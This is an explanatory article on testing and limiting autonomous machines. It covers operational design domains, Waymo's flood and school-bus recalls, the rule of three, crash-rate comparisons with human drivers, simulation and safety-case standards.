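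The agent asks for help unless the mentor has taken the same action on a sufficiently similar input. This rule assumes local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar one. The assumption does not hold for the warehouse robot, because late braking can be safe on a dry floor and unsafe on a wet one that looks the same. If the mentor approved late braking on the dry floor, the robot will not ask before braking late on the wet one.

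The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, and the agent's safety is measured against the mentor's. The slow replies in San Francisco violate the first assumption, and the wrong answer in Austin violates the second. The guarantee also concerns long periods of operation, and a robot with many sensors may need to ask a very large number of questions before most inputs resemble ones it has already asked about.

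*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, extends the approach to settings where an action affects the situations the agent faces later. This is closer to robotics, where a robot that drives into a narrow aisle may be unable to turn round.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor available. At each step, the agent can either follow its task policy, which may bring a limited reward or an arbitrarily large loss, or abstain, which always has a value of zero. They proved that a cautious algorithm can learn when to act and when to abstain, assuming that similar inputs have similar rewards and that inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

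It is reasonable to model a parked robot as able to abstain from a new job without penalty. A humanoid in mid-stride or an arm already swinging a full cup has no such option, so a robot would have to decide whether to abstain before it starts to move.

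## Restricting where and when a machine may operate

An operator can also keep a machine parked when conditions look too risky. Its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of use, may include only certain roads, weather and times of day. Such a limit doesn't improve the machine's behaviour in any condition. It lowers the risk by reducing the time the machine spends in conditions it handles badly:

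expected harm = Σ (hours in condition c) × (expected harm per hour in c)

where the sum covers every condition c. Suppose a driverless car spends 1 percent of its hours in severe storms, and those hours are 100 times as dangerous as the others. They then account for about half of the expected harm, so parking the car during storms halves the harm and costs 1 percent of the service. If the operator recognises only 80 percent of the storm hours in time, the reduction falls to about 40 percent.

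### How a domain is written and checked

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California regulators, sets out the domain for its driverless taxis in that state. The last column of the table gives an obvious way to check each condition:

| Condition | Waymo's stated domain in California | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Marked areas of Northern and Southern California | Compare the car's position with a map |
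| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads and parking lots | Map |
| Speed | All speed limits | Map |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road | Forecasts and the car's sensors |
| Time | Day and night | Clock |

A domain can also limit traffic density or require a working data connection, which matters for a car that may need a remote assistant.

Geographic limits are easy to enforce because the software can plan only routes that stay inside the map. Weather has no fixed boundary, and fog can thicken in the middle of a trip, so the car needs a fallback. Waymo designed its cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, when they encounter conditions outside their limits.

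Waymo also sets narrower limits within the approved domain and can change them by time of day, road feature or weather. The approved domain includes all rain, so Waymo relies on these temporary limits to keep the cars out of storms.

### The stated domain and the training data

A machine's stated domain can include combinations of conditions that its training data barely cover. Suppose a company has 100,000 hours of driving data, of which 5 percent were recorded in rain, 30 percent at night, 20 percent on fast roads and 1 percent in construction zones. If these conditions occur independently, only about 3 hours combine all four. A domain that includes all four can still look well supported, because the company has at least 1,000 hours of data on each one.

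The same can happen in a warehouse if the robot's domain requires a dry floor and the owner applies a slippery new coating. The floor is still within the domain, but the training data may contain nothing like it. The opposite mismatch, in which the domain excludes wet floors that the robot was trained on, makes the robot somewhat less useful but no more dangerous.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

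On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the federal regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and had continued at reduced speed. Floodwater from Salado Creek carried the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to the television station WPXI (2026), which cites the San Antonio Express-News. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on April 4.

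On the day the creek swept the car away, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict its fleet at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 automated driving systems in its cars capable of driverless operation. The defect was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

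The interim remedy therefore narrowed the cars' operating domain. This made them less likely to encounter deep water but did not correct how the software would respond to it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, said the full remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has finished that remedy. In late November, the company was still suspending service to keep its cars away from floods.

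### Detecting a hazard and responding to it

The San Antonio car detected the water but responded by slowing down, which does not help in water deep enough to lift a car. It helps only in shallower water, where tyres grip better at low speed. For a car that weighs 2,200 kilograms and has a flat underside of 4.5 by 1.8 metres, each 10 centimetres of water above the underside supports about 810 kilograms. At 20 centimetres, the tyres carry only about a quarter of the car's weight, and at 27 centimetres the car floats, if little water has leaked in. A current can then push it off the road, however slowly it was driving.

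The car didn't need to be sure that the water was too deep to turn back. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as taking a detour, the car should turn back whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 0.1 percent. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its report, so the public cannot tell whether the software judged the water passable or had no suitable rule for stopping. An earlier recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, involved a similar error. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

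Stopping can be the wrong response too. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo car that blocked a lane in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily. On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked traffic in at least two places, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. A stationary car in shallow water is much safer for its passengers than a floating one, but it can delay an ambulance. Turning around, or choosing another route before reaching the water, would usually be better.

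### Conditions that change during a trip

Waymo's flood restrictions relied partly on weather warnings, which came too late for a storm in Atlanta on May 20. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect.

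Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), was riding in another Waymo car that got stuck three times. By her account, it first tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church parking lot, so the fallback took it into the water. It then drove into a flooded street at normal speed, and later chose the more deeply flooded of two lanes under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out of the water twice. The car in San Antonio had detected the water and slowed, but if Knudsen is right about the speed, her car probably failed to detect the water at all in the second incident.

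By May 21, Waymo had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been on hold since late April. The Journal-Constitution also asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A limit based on weather does not protect against that kind of flood, just as keeping the warehouse robot away from the loading dock on rainy days does not protect against a burst pipe in another aisle.

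Some boundaries depend on facts the machine cannot measure, such as whether a warehouse floor is dry. A car's cameras and laser scanners can detect the surface of floodwater, but usually not its depth.

Operators can compensate by stopping service sooner, but they lose more hours of service. Suppose streets flood in 1 percent of hours, and forecasts warn of possible flooding in five times as many. To avoid the flooded hours, an operator would have to suspend service 5 percent of the time. In San Francisco on November 18, Waymo suspended service only after cars had blocked streets. Five days later it suspended service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms, and did not say when service would resume, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

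Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called such pauses responsible in the short term, but told Transport Topics (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*) that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather." A strict limit also keeps the company from collecting the data it would need to relax the limit, because parked cars record nothing about flooded roads. Smith suggested that Waymo might have to collect that data with people driving or supervising the cars.

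### Factories and homes

In a factory, people can change the surroundings to fit the machine's operating domain. They can keep the lighting constant, deliver every part in the same position and put a fence around a robot arm. They can also wire the fence's gate so that opening it stops the arm, which enforces the boundary without relying on the robot's perception. People have less control over conditions in a warehouse, because workers and goods move through it all day and a spill can happen at any time.

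Nobody can write a complete list of the conditions in a home. Even 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a child is in the room or a cup is full, have more than a million combinations, and the residents change those facts all day. A manufacturer can instead restrict the robot's tasks, for example by letting it carry laundry and closed containers but not knives or hot pans. This limits the harm that an unforeseen condition can cause, but a normally harmless task can still become dangerous in an unusual scene. For example, most such restrictions would let the robot move a desk lamp, even when the lamp's cord is caught on a glass pitcher.

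### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-like roads while a driver remains available to take over. The system may operate only within conditions that the manufacturer has declared and the regulation permits. It must detect when it is about to leave those conditions, prompt the driver to take over, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. When the point where those conditions end is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the prompt must come early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it. Such early notice is not possible when conditions change without warning, as in a sudden flood. The regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the US has not.

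In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, and does not approve a driverless car's operating domain in advance. However, after the existing limits failed in San Antonio, the recall there led to a federal record of a change in domain.

California requires manufacturers to get approval before deploying autonomous vehicles. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must state the domain in which its vehicles are designed to drive themselves and certify that they cannot do so in areas outside it. It must identify conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as fog, wet roads or construction zones, or explain how they safely stop driving themselves in those conditions. It must also describe how a vehicle recognises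 weather that calls for a stop, and what the vehicle does at the edge of its domain. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the state adopted the current rules on April 28, 2026.

The certification is strongest for boundaries on a map, because no manufacturer can make a car incapable of driving in conditions that the car cannot detect.

Before getting a first permit, the maker of an ordinary driverless car must test it for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. Expanding that domain requires 25,000 miles of testing. When Waymo searched its driving logs, reviewers kept difficult or unusual scenes from only about 0.03 percent of the miles. At that rate, 50,000 miles of testing would include about 15 miles with such scenes, possibly none of them involving a flood.

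The state sets some limits itself. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that heavy driverless trucks must mostly stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, because homes, schools and crowded city centres make those roads complex. Emergency officials can also designate an area that a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid. This could help in a flood, since officials on the spot may know about a closed street before any car reaches it.

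A company that wants to carry paying passengers needs a further approval. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger area that includes San Diego and Sacramento. The DMV had approved the larger domain the previous November, with new map boundaries but the same stated roads, speeds, weather and hours. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. The commission's staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking.

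The DMV can also narrow a domain it has approved. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo halted freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume them on June 25.

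The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on November 5 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California until the company demonstrates effective corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. It is still testing on freeways, with specialists behind the wheel ready to take over, to gather data on construction zones.

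## Testing whether a machine is safe in rare conditions

Waymo has to demonstrate that its corrections work before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways. A car can drive for months without meeting a closed construction zone, so a clean record may mean that the fault is gone, or only that the car has not met another closure. Statistics can show how strongly a clean record suggests that the fault is gone.

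### The rule of three

Suppose a machine causes harm with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n trials without harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

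If the warehouse robot makes 300 emergency stops without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1 percent. That 1 percent bound applies only to the mix of conditions in which the robot made those stops. If 1 percent of stops happen on a wet floor, there is a 5 percent chance that none of the 300 did.

Deaths on the road are far rarer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need

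3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made an early estimate of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the required distance, but it is inconclusive because a single death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, which differ from the city streets where Waymo has done most of its driving. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of deaths in the areas where it operates.

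Fatal crashes are so rare that even 50 million miles without one is weak evidence that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 involvements on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

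### How driverless crashes compare with human ones

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates becomes informative sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, sorts the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. Waymo now applies the same method to newer data.

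The human benchmark starts with police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them never reach the police. For 271.3 million miles, the main types of injury crash compare as follows:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
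|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

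These figures come from the company, but Teoh and colleagues found similar results using a different method. They read the crash descriptions that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in its 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Results for some crash types are based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate for crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but it had only three, so the true rate could be far lower or far higher.

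Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and the Waymo car is usually in front. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit another vehicle twice.

Most of Waymo's advantage would remain without the underreporting adjustment. The benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

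Driverless cars may have fewer injury crashes partly because they are often empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with a national sample of human ones. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raised the first figure to 44 percent, closing about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also 82 percent below the benchmark.

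Jang found that the federal data can also mislead because companies often tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting every towed car as a sign of a serious crash made reversing crashes look about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

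The comparison is with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone, so it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. It also provides little evidence about other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and federal rules do not require operators to report theirs.

### A good average and a bad exception

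A fleet's overall crash rate is the average of its rates in different conditions, weighted by how far it drives in each. Suppose driverless cars crash 82 percent less often than people on 99.9 percent of their miles, but 20 times as often on the remaining 0.1 percent. If the human rate is 1, the fleet's overall rate is

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.20

The fleet still looks 80 percent safer than human drivers, although it is extremely dangerous in one condition.

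Crash statistics also miss any fault that has not yet caused a crash. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit nobody, so these events added nothing to the crash counts.

Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Its cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. The two functions were dangerous together, although each was reasonable alone and the older one had not caused this problem before the update.

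Pooling data from many software versions can hide a fault of this kind. Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September and began to replace it on November 5. According to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*, opened that October, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. That makes roughly 15 million miles on the faulty release, about a twentieth of the distance the rule of three requires for a judgement about deaths. If releases change every few weeks, none will be driven far enough for such a judgement before it is replaced.

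### The same fault in every car

Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars covered by the recall had the defect. Human drivers rarely all make the same error. Suppose each of 3,000 drivers independently has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a traffic rule. About 30 will misunderstand it, and almost certainly no more than 60. If 3,000 cars run the same software, and that software has a 1 percent chance of containing the same misunderstanding, the expected number of affected cars is still 30, but the actual number is either zero or 3,000.

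Shared software also has advantages, because a mile driven by one car is evidence about all the others and one correction can reach the whole fleet. Waymo installed its school-bus update on every affected car between November 5 and 17. People have to learn one at a time, though a fine seems to work well. Police for the Austin school district told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of those cited in one term did not receive a second citation (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Waymo had received 24 citations by mid-January. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, since its citations went to a fleet rather than a single driver, but the district had reason to expect a corrected fault to stay corrected.

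### Did the correction work?

The district recorded further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12. In the January violation, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. An update that removed the original fault would not have prevented that error.

Waymo had also tried a staged test. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent it seven buses and a parking lot for four hours in early December, and Waymo brought two cars. The district said two or three more violations followed.

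Such a test can establish little. Suppose each car approached a bus every two minutes, for 240 approaches in all, and no car made a mistake. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 1.25 percent, which would mean 25 violations in a week with 2,000 encounters on real streets. A parking lot also lacks much of what surrounds a real bus stop, such as oncoming traffic and children who cross unexpectedly.

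In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

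Both statements could be true. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding of failure. The period after the update was also much longer than the period before it. If there had been four violations a month for two months before the update and one a month for nine months of school after it, 9 of the 17 would have come after the update, despite a 75 percent drop in the monthly rate. Still, the later violations show that the update did not end the behaviour.

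CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than people. People do pass school buses often. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations, and NTSB investigators found that five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on January 12. But these counts can't show which group does better, because they don't include how many times each group met a stopped bus. Citations also miss any violation that no camera or police officer recorded.

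### Simulating scenarios

Since road miles contain so few dangerous moments, developers also recreate such moments in a simulator. They can combine the results into an estimate of overall risk:

P(harm) = Σ P(scenario) × P(harm | scenario)

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This gives some evidence about how the software would affect deaths long before the fleet has driven far enough to measure the effect.

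However, the sum omits any scenario that nobody included. A collection of human crashes probably wouldn't contain one in which a car drove past a school bus as a courtesy. And if every simulated warehouse floor has the grip of a dry one, the robot will stop in time in every run.

### Searching for failures

Software can search for dangerous combinations of conditions, such as the floor's grip, the position of an obstacle and a person's walking speed. It varies these conditions and increasingly tests the combinations that leave the smallest safety margin. This finds failures in far fewer runs than random sampling, but the number of failures can't be used to estimate how often the machine would fail in ordinary use, because the search deliberately chooses hard cases.

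When engineers know how they chose the cases, they can correct for this with importance sampling. Let p(x) be how often condition x occurs in real use and q(x) how often it occurs in the test. The estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 percent of real floors are wet, but half of 1,000 simulated runs use a wet floor. The warehouse robot collides in 100 of the 500 wet runs and in none of the dry ones. Each collision counts for 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one collision in 500 runs. Random sampling would have produced only about two collisions in 1,000 runs, too few for a precise estimate.

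The estimated failure rate depends on p(x), the assumed probability of each condition, which may be little more than a guess. If the estimate assumes that 1 percent of floors are wet but the real figure is 3 percent, failures on wet floors will be three times as common as estimated. A search also covers only the quantities that engineers let it vary. If they left out the floor's grip, the search could run for years without finding failures caused by poor grip.

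### Changing one hazard at a time

A paired test compares two runs that differ in only one condition. To check whether the warehouse robot responds to water, engineers could send it down the same aisle with the same load, once with a wet floor and once with a dry one. If it starts braking at the same point both times, it is not responding to the water, even if it stops in time on both floors.

Tsai and colleagues propose a test of this type for the robot that has wiped up paint and must later wipe a chair. The final scene looks the same in every run, but the cloth's history varies. In the first version, someone has checked that the cloth is clean. In the second, an interruption cut the cleaning short. In the third, the robot's record merely lists the cloth as cleaned. Testers use washable paint and replaceable white fabric, so they can measure what the robot transfers without ruining furniture.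 A robot that acts on its task record will fail the third version even though it passes the first.

Paired tests show whether a machine uses a particular fact, but not how often that fact matters in ordinary use. They also cover only the facts that testers think to check. Testing hazards separately can miss harmful combinations, as with the two functions in Waymo's software.

### Safety cases and standards

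None of these methods is enough alone, so developers combine their results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. For the warehouse robot, the claim that it will not hit people might depend on three others: its sensors detect anyone in the aisle, it can stop within the clear distance, and the floor stays dry. Braking tests could support the second claim, and cleaning records the third. Setting the argument out this way helps a reviewer notice that cleaning records don't rule out a wet floor from a burst pipe.

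A safety case can omit a hazard, and the company that wrote it usually wants to sell the machine. Waymo evaluates each new configuration against acceptance criteria before release, but the August release still reached its fleet. A safety case therefore needs independent review, and developers have to revise it when events contradict it.

Several standards organise this work. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Applied to the warehouse robot, the scheme looks like this:

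| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clear, dry aisle | Rainwater near the loading dock |
| Unknown | A new wall colour that has no effect | A new floor coating that turns out to be slippery |

Developers try to make known hazards safe and to find unknown ones by testing machines and watching them in use. They can't count the hazards they haven't found, but they can estimate the chance of finding a new kind from the number of kinds they have seen only once. By Turing and Good's estimate, if 10 kinds of hazard each appeared only once in 1,000 hours of testing, the next hour has about a 1 percent chance of revealing a new kind.

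UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products and lists the subjects the safety case must cover. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, so two products that conform to it may differ greatly in safety. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and handle a network's errors.

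These standards are mostly voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation is law and applies from January 20, 2027. It covers industrial and mobile robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. If a machine uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, an outside body must assess that part before sale. A robot controlled by a neural network may avoid this requirement if a conventional scanner and brake perform the safety function. The wording is also open to dispute over whether the requirement applies to a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

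### How little evidence exists for robots in homes

Household and humanoid robots have no common record of operating hours and injuries comparable to the crash statistics for driverless cars. The public evidence consists mainly of task-completion benchmarks and laboratory trials numbering in the tens or hundreds. There is also no obvious human baseline for accidents such as spilling a hot drink while carrying it past a child. ISO 13482 covers the hazards of personal-care robots, including harm to pets and property. But Tsai and colleagues describe recent work on general-purpose robots as a set of agendas and designs, without an established way to show that a whole system is safe from request to outcome.

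Suppose a household robot performs 20 tasks a day, and its maker wants to show that it causes serious harm no more than once in ten years of use, or once in 73,000 tasks. By the rule of three, this requires about 219,000 tasks without serious harm. By comparison, CORE, the system that keeps robots out of areas marked by warning signs, was tested in 30 trials on a real robot.

A hundred robots in a hundred homes could complete 219,000 tasks in less than four months, but their record would be much weaker evidence of how safely they would act in homes unlike those hundred.
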